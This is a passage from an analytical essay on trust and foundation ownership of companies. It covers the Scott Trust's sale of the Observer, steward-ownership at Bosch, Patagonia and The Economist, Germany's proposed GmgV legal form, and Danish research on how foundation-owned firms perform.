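The trust was right that the wording of its purpose did not oblige it to keep the Observer, but the wording did not require a sale either. If the Observer had come to lose £5 million a year, an invented figure, the trust could have covered the loss indefinitely without endangering the Guardian, because it would have been only 0.4% of the endowment. The better argument for selling is that the Guardian's managers were focused on building a global, digital business and were unlikely to give a British Sunday paper the website and marketing it needed.

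The staff had nowhere to take their complaint. Viner sat on the trust's board and publicly supported the sale. The working journalist on the board was not there to represent the staff, and no director had the job of speaking for the Observer. The strike came only months after a round of redundancies in the summer of 2024, according to Press Gazette's report on that year's accounts. A trust can lose the confidence of a newspaper's staff by making unpopular decisions, even when those decisions are within its legal powers, and there is little sign that the Scott Trust had prepared for this.

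### The Observer under Tortoise

Many of the Observer's 70 or so editorial staff left rather than move, with estimates ranging from about a third to 60%. *What happens when five seasoned journalists embrace the creator economy?* gives the higher figure. In it, Sarah Donaldson, who worked on the paper's New Review supplement, says some people "didn't feel at home in the new culture".

Tortoise also ended the contract of Carole Cadwalladr, a freelance who had written for the Observer for 20 years and had publicly criticised the deal. The report *Carole Cadwalladr dropped by Tortoise ahead of Observer takeover* records the NUJ's "serious concern" about the timing. Guardian managers had given the union assurances about contractors like her to prevent further strikes. Whatever Tortoise's reasons were, those assurances depended on a company the Guardian did not control.

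The results were mixed for the rest of 2025. Tobitt's *Observer growth 'on plan' says co-CEO nine months after Tortoise takeover* reported that the paper had launched its own website and, in November, a paywall. An investigation into the memoir *The Salt Path* raised the paper's monthly British audience from 1.6 million in June to 2.6 million in July, but by November it was back to 1.7 million. The co-chief executive, Richard Furness, said that newsstand sales were falling by less than 10% a year despite a higher cover price, and that he could not imagine a more positive position. The paper does not publish its circulation, so outsiders cannot check his claim about sales. Press Gazette also reported that, five months after the takeover, casual staff received an email saying they should expect "considerably fewer" shifts than in recent years.

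In March 2026, less than a year after the sale, the Observer offered voluntary redundancy to its entire workforce of 140. HR Grapevine's *The Observer offers voluntary redundancy to all staff amid digital pivot* (2026) added that compulsory cuts could follow if too few people accepted. The offer bore out the strikers' fears about jobs, though it doesn't prove that the paper would have been safer with the Guardian, which was also making cuts. But the trust had told its staff that the sale would secure the Observer's future, and it could no longer do much to secure it.

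Five of those who left, including Donaldson and Cadwalladr, founded the Nerve, a publication built around newsletters. It had 5,000 paying subscribers within a year and said it was financially sustainable (Tobitt, 2026, *The Nerve reaches 5,000 paying subscribers in first year*).

### The Guardian's finances since the sale

The Guardian has grown since selling the Observer. GMG's revenue rose 2% to £282 million in the year to March 2026 (Ponsford, 2026, *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation*). The sale had removed about £18 million a year in print revenue, so the remaining business grew by roughly 9%. Online readers paid £126 million, 17% more than the year before. Editorial staff fell from 913 to 865, mainly because of the sale, but in June 2026 the Guardian announced plans for about 55 new jobs, some outside the newsroom (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian to create 55 jobs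 in digital and global push*).

The endowment grew by about £100 million over the same year, to £1.35 billion. It was worth £1.14 billion in 2021, according to Wikipedia's *Guardian Media Group*, so it has gained value while paying for the Guardian's losses.

Those losses are shrinking, though how fast depends on the measure. GMG prefers adjusted cash flow, which counts the cash items its managers consider most important. On this measure, the shortfall fell by a third in the year to March 2025 and fell again the following year. But the adjusted operating loss fell only from £33.9 million to £32.7 million in the year to March 2025. The group aims to break even on cash, excluding strategic investments, and has some freedom to decide which spending counts as strategic. The trust has therefore become stricter than it was before 2016, but it has not required the Guardian to live within its income.

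Trust ownership may bring in money. Reader donations made up 70.7% of the Guardian's American revenue in the latest financial year, and Bateson told the news site Axios that the paper's nonprofit structure was one reason for their growth (*Scoop*, 2026). This is plausible, since people are more willing to donate when no proprietor can pocket the money. But nobody has measured how many donors would have given without that structure, and Bateson also credited the paper's global perspective and free access.

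### Comparisons with other owners

No public evidence from these episodes shows the trust telling an editor what to print. In December 2024, the month the trust agreed the sale, the Guardian published the article on Tortoise's losses and staff cuts, along with its own journalists' objections to the deal. This was a modest test because the facts were public. A board may also have no need to give its editors orders if it chooses them carefully.

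The Washington Post is a useful contrast. In 2016 its owner, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, was also funding heavy spending on growth. In October 2024 Bezos stopped the paper from endorsing a presidential candidate, and more than 200,000 subscribers cancelled within days. In February 2026 its managers announced cuts to every department and the closure of its sports and books sections (CJR, *A Dismantling of the Washington Post*, 2026). Bezos was far richer than the Scott Trust, so a shortage of money cannot explain the difference. Sunde wrote in a letter published in January 2026 that an owner must be ready to back its editors and journalists "when tested" (Scott Trust, *A stabilising force in a fractured world*, 2026).

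A conventional owner can evidently support a serious newspaper too, at least one whose readers will pay for business news. The Financial Times belongs to Nikkei, a Japanese media company, and had record revenue of £566 million in 2025, about twice the Guardian's, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025*.

Comparing the Guardian with either paper can't show what the trust contributed, because both differ from the Guardian in readers and market as well as owner. A proper comparison would need a liberal British newspaper that was free to read online, backed by more than £1 billion and owned by an ordinary company. The closest case is the Observer, which had the same owner as the Guardian until 2025. But when it left the trust's control, it also lost its place on the Guardian's website, the backing of the endowment and a large share of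 its journalists, so any of these changes could have caused its later troubles.

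## Separating votes from profits: Bosch, Patagonia, The Economist and the veto share

The Scott Trust owns all of GMG, so one board controls the votes, the profits and the endowment. Other founders separate the votes from the profits because they want to protect the votes but need outside investors, or want the profits to go to charity. Bosch, the German engineering company, and Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing maker, have each given almost all the votes to one body and almost all the profits to another. Smaller firms often leave the votes with their managers and give an outside foundation a veto over any sale. At The Economist, investors hold the votes and receive the profits, but trustees must approve the choice of editor and chair.

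### Bosch

Robert Bosch founded his company in Stuttgart in 1886 and died in 1942. In the 1960s his heirs passed most of the shares to a charitable company, now called the Robert Bosch Stiftung, which is funded by the dividends. In *The Bosch Constitution*, the foundation explains that as a charity it does not engage in business, so it transferred its votes to a separate partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG. Bosch says the partnership's task is to safeguard the company's long-term existence and especially its financial independence.

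The foundation now has about 94% of the capital but no votes, while the Industrietreuhand has about 93% of the votes and practically no capital. The founder's descendants have the other 7% of the votes. They used to own a matching share of the capital, but the Robert Bosch Stiftung (2020) announced that the family was giving it to two non-profit bodies and keeping only 0.001%. If Bosch paid out €100 million, about €94 million would go to the foundation, most of the rest to the family's charity, and almost nothing to the holders of the votes.

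The Industrietreuhand appoints Bosch's managers only indirectly, through the supervisory board. Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers, and a management board, which runs the business. The shareholders, in practice the Industrietreuhand, fill ten of the 20 seats on Bosch's supervisory board, and employees and trade unions fill the other ten. The chair comes from the shareholders' side and has a second vote to break ties, so the Industrietreuhand's nominees can prevail if they vote together.

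Managers sit on this voting body. The partners choose their own successors, and the group has usually included the serving chief executive, former Bosch executives, a member of the family, and outsiders from business and science. Stefan Asenkerschbaumer was Bosch's finance chief until the end of 2021, then became both a managing partner of the Industrietreuhand and chair of the supervisory board. People like him know the company far better than a typical trustee does, but they may also have to judge plans they drew up or colleagues they promoted.

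### Patagonia

Yvon Chouinard, who founded Patagonia, wanted to give away his wealth while preserving the company's values. In a letter published by Patagonia in September 2022, he said he could not be sure a buyer would keep those values or the staff, and that a stock market listing would have been a disaster. His family instead split the shares into two classes. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, which make up 2% of the total, and a non-profit called the Holdfast Collective received the non-voting 98%. The Holdfast Collective gets whatever cash Patagonia does not reinvest and spends it on environmental causes.

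The trust approves key decisions, including appointments to the company's board and changes to its charter, according to Fortune (2022). If the board fails to remove a chief executive who abuses the position, the trust can do so, Fast Company Middle East reported. An independent "protector" monitors the trust and can enforce its purpose, much like the enforcer in Delaware's statute.

Family members and their closest advisers oversee the trust. The family also elects its leadership and has seats on Patagonia's board. Chouinard wrote that Earth was now the company's only shareholder. Fortune called that description overly altruistic, since the family had given away the profits and kept control. The criticism is fair, but the family gave up a company worth about $3 billion and can no longer profit from selling it. The trust will face a harder problem when the people choosing its leaders never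 worked with Chouinard. Bosch has already faced this problem and relied on former managers more than on descendants.

### The veto share

A partnership or trust with its own board is expensive for a company with 20 employees. The Purpose Foundation promotes the veto share, also called a golden share, as a cheaper substitute. Ecosia, a German search engine that uses its profits to plant trees, has one, and so does the Finnish software company Sharetribe.

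In the usual version, the veto share carries 1% of the votes, according to the *Steward Ownership* page of the website Impact Terms. An outside foundation holds it, and the people who run the firm hold the other 99%. These voting shareholders, whom the founders call stewards, must pass their votes to a successor when they leave and cannot sell them to the highest bidder. Any investors own shares or other claims that bring money but no votes. Thomas (2023), in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, describes an American version in which managers hold all the votes of a public benefit corporation, investors hold all the economic rights, and an independent foundation holds only vetoes.

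One percent of the votes normally isn't enough to block a decision, because in a German limited company three-quarters of the votes cast can change the articles. So the founders write into the articles that a few decisions also need the veto shareholder's consent: a sale of the company and any change that would rejoin votes and profits or remove the veto.

Everything else stays with the stewards, including products, pay, borrowing, redundancies and the choice of managing directors. They elect the managers by an ordinary vote, and since most stewards are managers, they are largely electing themselves. Suppose three founders have 33% of the votes each and the foundation has 1%. Any two founders can dismiss the third. If all three agree on a bad strategy, nobody can dismiss them, because the foundation has a veto but cannot appoint managers. The founders share at the news agency Reuters also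 works by blocking decisions, but Reuters has many outside shareholders, who elect the directors.

A veto shareholder protects the rule that nobody may take the company's value for personal gain, but relies on the managers to uphold its purpose, so it is not a controlling trust.

### The Economist

The Economist's trustees have an even narrower job. The arrangement dates from the late 1920s, when a group of investors bought the paper and its staff wanted a guarantee that the new owners would not control its opinions. The trustees hold 100 trust shares, which pay no dividends and carry no vote in the election of directors. But the trustees can veto the appointment of the editor or the company's chair, and any transfer of the special shares whose holders elect the board.

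The largest investor in The Economist Group is Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family. It owns 43.4% of the capital, but the articles cap any shareholder at 20% of the votes. Holders of one class of special shares elect seven of the 13 directors, and Exor, which owns the other class, elects the remaining six. The board chooses the chief executive without consulting the trustees. The trustees come from outside the company and have included a former cabinet minister and a former head of the civil service.

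A right of consent is weaker than the Scott Trust's right to appoint. The Economist's trustees can reject a candidate they think an owner has planted, but they cannot appoint their own, and if the board keeps proposing mediocre candidates, they can only keep refusing. But a right of consent suits part-time trustees, who need no view on strategy and little information about the business because they only have to judge one person at a time. It also lets The Economist have demanding commercial owners, who watch the accounts because their own money is at stake.

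| | Who votes for the board | Who gets the profits | What the protecting body can do | Are managers on that body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Industrietreuhand (about 93%) and family (about 7%), for half the supervisory board | Foundation (about 94% of capital), a family charity (about 5%) | Choose the shareholders' half of the supervisory board | Yes, usually including the chief executive |
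| Patagonia | Purpose trust (100%) | Holdfast Collective (98% of shares), purpose trust (2%) | Approve directors and charter changes, and remove the chief executive if the board does not | Family members and advisers oversee it |
| Firm with a veto share | Stewards, mostly managers (99%), and veto foundation (1%) | Varies: investors, a charity or the firm itself | Block a sale or a change to the structure | No, but managers hold most of the other votes |
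| The Economist | Holders of special shares, with no shareholder above 20% of the votes | Investors, in proportion to their shares (Exor 43.4%) | Refuse a proposed editor, chair or transfer of special shares | No |

### An offer to buy the company

If a rival offered to buy an ordinary company for twice what it was worth, most shareholders would accept and the board would struggle to refuse.

At Bosch, the foundation would gain the most from a sale. It is the only party with a respectable reason to approve one, since it could do far more charitable work with the money, but it has no votes. The Industrietreuhand's partners would make the decision, and they would earn nothing from a sale and have the task of keeping Bosch independent. Danish industrial foundations usually have both the votes and the dividends, so their boards have to weigh the charity's interest against the firm's.

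Bosch's independence depends on its partners continuing to want it, whereas Patagonia says its trust can never sell its stock. A permanent ban protects better against greed or a change of heart, but it could become a problem if a sale were ever the only way to keep the business, its staff and its values together.

A foundation with a veto share can block a sale even if all the stewards want it. This protection depends on the foundation being reliable, and one organisation may hold the veto in many companies. *„Verantwortungseigentum“ als Rechtsform für Unternehmen?* (Eilfort 2026), a hostile paper from the German free-market think tank Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, quotes the lawyer Samy Sharaf's complaint about the network around the Purpose Foundation. Sharaf found the same executive in senior positions at bodies that advise steward-owned firms, finance them and check that they keep the rules.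 A body that earns fees or returns from a company may be reluctant to refuse it something. The organisations replied that they are legally separate and that overlapping roles do not automatically create a conflict of interest. Both points are correct, but a founder would still do better to choose a veto holder that has no money in the firm.

In 2015 Pearson, the publishing group that owned half of The Economist, sold its stake. Exor bought most of it for £287 million, the company bought back the rest, and the new articles included the 20% cap on votes. The trustees gave the consent that the sale required, and the editor kept her job. Shares in a company whose trustees have a right of consent can therefore still be sold, on terms that prevent the new owner from taking control. That same summer Pearson sold the Financial Times, which had no such trustees, outright to Nikkei.

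### A severe loss

The protections that block a takeover help much less when the company is losing money. It then needs new managers and new capital, and the four arrangements differ greatly in how they meet those needs.

The Industrietreuhand can change its half of Bosch's supervisory board, which can then replace the managers. Patagonia's trust can refuse to reappoint directors and, as a last resort, remove the chief executive. Both have the power to act, but neither would lose much money by failing to use it. The veto foundation has no such power, so stewards who caused a loss would have to vote themselves out. This makes it the weakest of the designs against bad management. The Economist's is the strongest, because investors who are losing money elect its directors and can press for a new chief executive without the trustees. The trustees would still have to approve a new chair, which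 might delay a rescue, but they would find it hard to refuse a competent candidate.

If Bosch and Patagonia need capital, they can first stop paying dividends, which would reduce their charities' income. After that, they can borrow, sell parts of the business or offer shares without votes. Investors in a failing company usually want control in exchange for their money, but the structure forbids giving it to them. Stewards in a small firm face the same difficulty with fewer assets to sell. Thomas thinks distrust between managers and investors is the main reason companies with a social mission stay small, because neither side has a legal guarantee that the other will pursue both profit and purpose. A veto share gives investors some assurance that managers cannot abandon the mission, but no assurance that they will run the company well.

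None of these arrangements offers much protection if the company becomes insolvent, because an administrator works for the creditors and can usually sell the business to the highest bidder.

### Bosch's job cuts

In September 2025 Bosch announced that it would cut about 13,000 jobs by the end of 2030, nearly all of them in Germany and most of them in its car-parts division. The cuts amounted to about a tenth of its German workforce and added to some 9,000 announced the year before. The programme continued in 2026. Carmakers were buying fewer parts than Bosch had planned for, electric cars were spreading more slowly in Europe, and Chinese suppliers were cheaper. Bosch's operating profit fell from 3.5% of sales in 2024 to about 2% in 2025, against a target of 7%.

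Nobody could blame the cuts on impatient shareholders, because Bosch has none who can vote. The Industrietreuhand's task is to preserve the company and its financial independence. It has no duty to preserve any particular job, although the cuts surprised some people who had taken steward-ownership to mean secure jobs. Independence may even have made the cuts more urgent. Bosch has to pay for new factories with profits and loans, whereas a listed company with a 2% margin can sell new shares. Low profits therefore threaten the independence that Bosch's voting partners are supposed to protect.

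Other suppliers' decisions suggest that ownership made little difference to whether companies cut jobs. ZF Friedrichshafen, which also belongs mainly to a foundation, said in 2024 that it would cut up to 14,000 jobs in Germany. Continental, a listed company, announced about 10,000 job cuts in 2024 and early 2025. Bosch did promise its works council and trade union that it would make no compulsory redundancies in its German car-parts business before the end of 2027, but German workers win similar promises from listed companies.

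Steward-ownership did give Bosch the freedom to invest during the slump. In August 2025, a few weeks before it announced the cuts, it completed its largest purchase ever, an air-conditioning business that cost about €7 billion. Investors worried about the next quarter might well have objected. The employees who were about to lose their jobs also had reason to object, but their representatives hold half the supervisory board's seats without the tie-breaking vote.

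### Germany's proposed legal form

Bosch's structure took lawyers years to build, and few small firms could afford to copy it. The Purpose Foundation presents the veto share as a solution while Germany has no special legal form for steward-owned companies. The German government plans to create one, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (GmgV), or "company with tied assets". This form would replace the outside veto holder with a rule in the statute.

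Campaigners founded an association to promote the idea in 2019, and the governing parties adopted it in their coalition agreements of 2021 and 2025. In February 2026 the justice and finance ministries published a six-page framework, *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026). On 7 July, Green members of parliament were still asking the government for a bill in a motion by Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues (2026), *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen*. In early November a critic's press release, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), still described the form as planned and relied on the framework.

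Under the framework, a GmgV would have members instead of shareholders. They could not sell or bequeath their membership, and the company would decide whom to admit. It could never distribute its profits. A departing member would get back at most what they had put in. If the company closed, anything left after debts would go to another GmgV or to the state. No later vote could lift this asset lock, and the company could not escape it by converting into another German legal form. An auditing association like those that already check German cooperatives would inspect the accounts every year or two.

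The ministries want to stop members' interest in profits from influencing the company's decisions. Eilfort finds this astonishing, because the prospect of profit normally makes owners careful. A member of a GmgV could lose only a small contribution and gain only a salary. The trade union federation DGB (2026), which rarely agrees with free-market think tanks, shares this worry. It warns of a structural lack of control, because management alone would have the use of the locked assets and members without a share in the profits would have less reason to monitor management. Managers could then drain the company through inflated pay, licence fees or rents.

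The framework could allow a founder to become entrenched as manager. It generally gives each member one vote and requires directors to be members, but a founder who brings in a company could keep extra votes or a veto. A GmgV with no more than 20 members could also have a single manager and no supervisory board. In a small company, the founder might therefore run the business, dominate the votes and decide who joins. The auditors would check whether anyone had taken money out, not whether the founder managed the business well. The ministries concede that they still have to work out how to ensure continuous oversight.

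Supporters reply that money is only one reason people run companies well. Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum (2022), the association behind the campaign, argued that entrepreneurs have many motives for seeking commercial success, and that each firm needs governance rules that suit it. The framework would also give employees a substantial say. Both points are somewhat persuasive, and pride in the founder's work seems to keep many Danish foundation boards attentive. But a young GmgV might have neither an admired founder nor a separate foundation board above it.

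Beck and colleagues would restore some of the lost incentive by allowing performance-related pay and loans whose interest depends on profits, both of which the ministries would ban. This would help companies recruit managers and raise money. *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), from the Deutscher Anwaltverein (the German bar association), also lists more difficult financing among its concerns. But allowing such pay and loans would also give insiders ways to take profits out. However the drafters word the rules, they will have to accept a looser lock if they want stronger incentives.

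Other critics think the form is unnecessary. The finance ministry's scientific advisers, whom Eilfort quotes, pointed out that companies can already keep out unwanted buyers by restricting the transfer of shares. But the owners who adopt such a restriction can later agree to drop it, and campaigners want a promise that nobody can undo. Hirte (2026), a commercial lawyer and former member of parliament, expects later generations of members who no longer accept the permanent lock to look for ways around it, so he wants the law to define the locked assets broadly.

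Demand is also in dispute. Beck and colleagues cite a survey of 417 family firms in which 72% favoured such a legal form and 42% could imagine using it. Eilfort objects that the firms that took part were probably those already interested, and compares the question to an offer of free beer. *Rahmenkonzept des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz* (2026), published by DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, calls the plan the wrong priority. Tax could reduce demand further. The ministries propose a periodic charge in place of inheritance tax, because the company's wealth would never pass to an heir. The Greens oppose the charge, arguing that members inherit nothing.

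Even a perfect asset lock would protect only the company's money. Eilfort complains that a GmgV could pursue any kind of business, but Beck and colleagues want this freedom because firms in every industry need successors. The ministries are considering whether to let founders make other rules permanent, such as what the business does or whether it may be sold. Without such a rule, the members of a GmgV that published a newspaper could close the paper and use the company's money to buy a hotel.

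## What research finds on foundation-controlled companies

Critics of Germany's proposed legal form expect people who cannot profit from a company to neglect it. Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies for researchers to test that prediction. Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, and his co-authors have done most of this work, and they have found that foundation-owned companies earn about as much as others, borrow less and last longer. It is much less certain that foundation ownership is the reason, and researchers have hardly studied whether the companies kept to their purpose.

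### Profits in Denmark

Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, compared the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992. The foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. This surprised him because such companies seem to ignore the textbook rules that owners should maximise profits and spread their risks.

Hansmann and Thomsen compare those years with two later samples. The table gives average return on equity, a year's profit as a percentage of the shareholders' money in the company.

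| Period | Dispersed investors | Families | Foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1992 | 10.9% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| 1995–2002 | 9.1% | 12.4% | 14.5% |
| 2003–2008 | 12.7% (all listed companies) | – | 11.1% |

All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the last period, returns also varied less among the foundation-owned companies.

Hansmann and Thomsen give reasons to discount even this modest result. Foreign companies often buy the most profitable Danish firms, which then leave the stock exchange and are no longer counted in the comparison. Foundations usually refuse to sell, so their best companies are still counted.

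Foundation-owned companies also find it harder to raise money, which can make their performance look better than it is. A company whose capital costs 7% would profit from both a project that returns 15% and one that returns 9%. If it can fund only the first, its average return is higher but its total profit is lower. Averages also hide differences by size, since larger foundation-owned companies tend to outperform their rivals and smaller ones tend to lag behind.

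### Survival, debt and managers

In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 other Danish companies from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving past age 40, versus 10% for the others.

Much of that gap comes from timing. A founder might typically hand over a company about 30 years after starting it, so companies that fail young almost never have a foundation as owner. A fairer comparison includes only companies that reached the age of 30. Of these, 80% of the ordinary ones had gone by the age of 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This comparison still favours foundation ownership, because a company that passed to a foundation at 45 had to survive until then.

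The researchers also counted a company as gone if it disappeared in a merger, so a firm that sold itself for an excellent price could count the same as one that went bankrupt. Foundation-owned companies last longer partly because foundations rarely sell them. The founder may have wanted this, but it doesn't show that the companies were better run. Once the researchers took size and profits into account, foundation-owned companies were no less likely than family firms to close or merge.

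The evidence on debt is stronger. Foundation-owned companies have less of it, which can make a bad year easier to survive. Shareholders' money financed 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at other companies. After adjusting for size, profits and industry, Thomsen and colleagues put the difference at 11 percentage points, or 6 points when they compared foundation-owned companies only with family firms.

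Managers left foundation-owned companies less often than other companies, which could reflect either stability or complacency. After a loss, however, departures rose more at foundation-owned companies than at others, which suggests that complacency was not the whole explanation. The difference was especially large compared with family firms, where an owner may have to dismiss a relative. Among large companies, the difference could have been due to chance.

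Foundations' reputation for patient investment has less support. Thomsen and colleagues scored companies from 0 to 1 on nine accounting measures of long-term behaviour, and foundation-owned companies averaged 0.48 against 0.46 for the others. The foundation-owned companies' advantage came mainly from how they financed themselves. Large foundation-owned companies scored lower on investment than other large companies.

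### Germany and the 2025 international study

Foundation-owned firms have become increasingly popular in Germany, according to *Foundation-owned firms in Germany* (Hosseini-Görge, 2018), but their results are less favourable than those in Denmark. They perform slightly worse financially than similar family firms and use more labour, though they pay about the same wages and hire and fire in much the same way. They also finance themselves more cautiously. German firms with employee representatives on the supervisory board use more labour too, so employees may gain influence when no owner is pressing for profit. An investor would consider that a failure, but a founder who cared about jobs might not.

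Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2025) is the broadest comparison. It covers 296 listed companies between 2001 and 2020, drawn from a search of more than 40 countries. It matches each foundation-owned company with others of similar size in the same industry. Gaps in the data left only 97 foundation-owned companies.

Foundation-owned companies earned 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points more on their assets each year than comparable companies. Investors also valued them more highly. Schröder and Thomsen measured this with Tobin's q, the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by the book value of its assets. The average was about 1.5, and foundation-owned companies were about 0.5 higher after adjustment. Their share prices also reacted better to acquisition announcements, although economists often expect managers without a demanding owner to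 overpay for other companies.

The 2008 financial crisis was a harder test because it hit every company while ownership stayed the same. Foundation-owned companies maintained their valuations better afterwards and seem to have cut fewer jobs, though the evidence on jobs is weak. Schröder and Thomsen conclude only that companies whose founders choose this arrangement can compete financially with others, not that foundations are better owners.

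### Measuring managerial distance

None of these comparisons explains why some foundations are better owners than others. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, tried to find out by comparing 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Each foundation had more than half the votes in its company and so controlled it. The foundations differed in how closely their boards were involved with the companies, which Hansmann and Thomsen call managerial distance.

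At one extreme, the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the company, the foundation has no staff or office, and board members just state which body they are acting for. At the other, the foundation has a separate board and office, controls several companies, and shares the capital with outside investors who can trade their shares on the stock exchange.

The index awards one point for each of six features. The table shows the average return on assets (profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the company owns) with and without each feature.

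| Feature that earns a point | Return without it | Return with it |
|---|---|---|
| No more than two people sit on both boards | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| Outsiders own part of the company's capital | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| The company's shares trade on the stock exchange | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| The foundation owns more than one company | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| The foundation and the company have different addresses | 4.4% | 7.3% |
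| The foundation's charter sets a general charitable purpose | 4.4% | 5.4% |

Hansmann and Thomsen included each feature for a reason. A second company gives the board something to compare the first with. A board that must raise money for charity has a reason to want profits, although the difference they found for this feature was too small to rule out chance.

The features tend to occur together, so the raw gaps exaggerate the effect of any one of them. After adjusting for size, debt, industry and year, Hansmann and Thomsen found that each extra point went with a return on assets about one percentage point higher. That is a large difference, since the average return was only 5.1%. For a hypothetical company with assets of 1 billion kroner, it would mean about 10 million kroner more profit a year.

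In the first version of the index, a listed company automatically scored two points, one for its listing and one for having outside owners. The 2018 revision, which covered 110 companies, removed this double counting. Each additional point was then associated with a return 1.1 percentage points higher. Companies that scored 0 or 1 earned about 3% on their assets, while the few that scored 5 earned 12.6%.

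In the 2018 version, companies did best, earning 9.4%, when some of the foundation's board members, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. Companies earned 4.0% where the two boards were identical and 3.5% where they had no members in common. This fits Hansmann and Thomsen's view that a small overlap keeps a foundation informed, but the 3.5% figure is based on only 7% of the observations, equivalent to about eight companies.

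Hansmann and Thomsen also looked at changes of chief executive, which a foundation can influence through the directors it chooses. About 6.5% of chief executives left each year, which is low by international standards. In the 2013 version, each extra point on the index almost doubled the odds of a change. Companies with higher scores were more likely to change their chief executive when profits were poor, but companies with a score of zero were not. The data do not distinguish dismissals from retirements.

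### The "virtual owner"

Hansmann and Thomsen argue that distance from the company's managers turns a foundation's board into a "virtual owner", whose members see the company much as outside owners would, even though they cannot keep the profits.

Hansmann and Thomsen offer several explanations for why distance between a foundation's board and the company's managers might help. Managers have fewer chances to lobby a board they seldom meet. Board members are also less likely to share the managers' overconfidence or to cling to a failing project. Hansmann and Thomsen put most weight on the board members' identification with the founder, which distance may also strengthen.

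Less lobbying and clearer judgement could explain why distant boards do better than close ones, but not why board members would work hard at all. Identification would explain their effort.

This is plausible, but the study didn't measure how board members felt about their work. When Hansmann and Thomsen looked only at companies wholly owned by a foundation, the link between distance and profit became small and could have been due to chance. If board members' sense of ownership were the main cause, it should have helped those companies too. A simpler explanation may be that outside investors, who do have money at stake, did much of the monitoring. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest instead that board members try harder when investors without control depend on them. Either way, the index is of little use for judging a company like Guardian Media Group, which has no outside shareholders.

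The effect of a stock market listing is also unclear. Listed companies did far better in the Danish sample, but Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies earned about 3.4 percentage points less on their assets than similar unlisted ones. The researchers think outside shareholders may push for short-term earnings. A listing probably helps a board judge the company by its share price, but it may also bring pressures the founder wanted to avoid.

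### Does distance raise profits?

Profits could also create distance, because a successful company can list its shares more easily and its foundation can better afford a separate office or a second company. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that most of the foundations acquired their structures by accident, through the founder's family circumstances and friendships. They also found that companies with higher scores in 1998 earned more between 2003 and 2008, while companies with higher profits in 1998 did not go on to have higher scores. This supports their view, though a single year's profit is a rough guide to a company's strength.

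In a stricter test that compared each company only with itself over time, the link almost vanished, falling to 0.06 of a percentage point for each point on the index. Few companies' scores had changed much in five years, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. But the evidence for a link then comes from comparing different companies, and those with distant boards may have had other advantages that nobody measured.

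Denmark's failed savings banks fit the theory, because the law had required a majority of each foundation's board to also sit on the bank's board. Parliament abolished the rule in 2011, after seeing early results from this research. But the banks had other weaknesses, including a long record of mediocre results before foundations took them over.

### Strong companies and missing failures

Comparisons between foundation-owned and ordinary companies can also mislead because founders rarely set up a foundation to own a failing business, so foundations tend to start with strong ones. Schröder and Thomsen accept this but doubt that it explains their results, because the foundations in their sample had held their shares for 44 years on average, and unusually high profits normally fade within about five years.

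That answer deals with a head start but not with survivorship bias. A foundation that lost its company in the 1980s could not appear in a sample that begins in 2001 or 2003, so the long average holding period partly reflects the absence of earlier failures. Ordinary companies fail too, but researchers would need to follow every foundation from its creation to know whether foundations lose their companies less often.

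Danish conditions may matter as well. Until 1987, a founder could give shares to a foundation without paying inheritance or capital gains tax, so some may have chosen a foundation to save money, but this should not have raised profits decades later. Supervision is more important. Danish foundations must publish audited accounts that disclose deals in which board members have a conflict of interest, which makes it harder for them to enrich themselves, while a trust elsewhere may publish nothing. Hansmann and Thomsen point out that results vary widely within Denmark, so Danish honesty cannot explain everything, and the international study makes a purely Danish explanation less likely.

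The research also depends heavily on a few people and on money from foundations. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the project behind the group's 2018 paper, which had not mentioned their support. Schröder and Thomsen list similar support in their paper. The funding doesn't make the findings wrong, and several are unflattering to foundations, but independent replication would be valuable. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022), in *Enterprise Foundations*, call the literature "limited, but growing". The only American study that Hansmann and Thomsen discuss, an analysis of Hershey's share price, is critical of trust control.

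### Profit is a poor measure of purpose

Some foundations exist mainly to keep a company going. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which controls the Danish company Hempel, ranks the continuation and development of the foundation's companies ahead of charity, so the foundation is doing most of what its founder asked if Hempel survives and makes money.

Studies of survival and profit don't measure whether a company serves other purposes. A newspaper that survived for a century by printing whatever its advertisers wanted would count as a success in these studies, as would a clothing company that increased its profits by dropping its environmental standards. A company that gave up profits to keep a promise would look like a failure.

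Schröder and Thomsen come a little closer to measuring purpose. They found that foundation-owned companies were more likely than others to publish a statement of purpose that went beyond profit, particularly if the foundation was charitable. But a company can publish such a statement and ignore it. They also cite their earlier work, in which foundation-owned companies did better on environmental and social measures. This is better evidence because it concerns conduct, but general ratings don't show whether a company followed its own charter. In *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Thomsen adds that such results require exceptional leadership and sound governance.

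A proper test, which none of the studies described here carries out, would start from the charters. Researchers would record what each founder asked for, find occasions when following those wishes was expensive, and check what the company did. They would also need to compare the results with ordinary companies that had made similar promises.

### Trusts without capital

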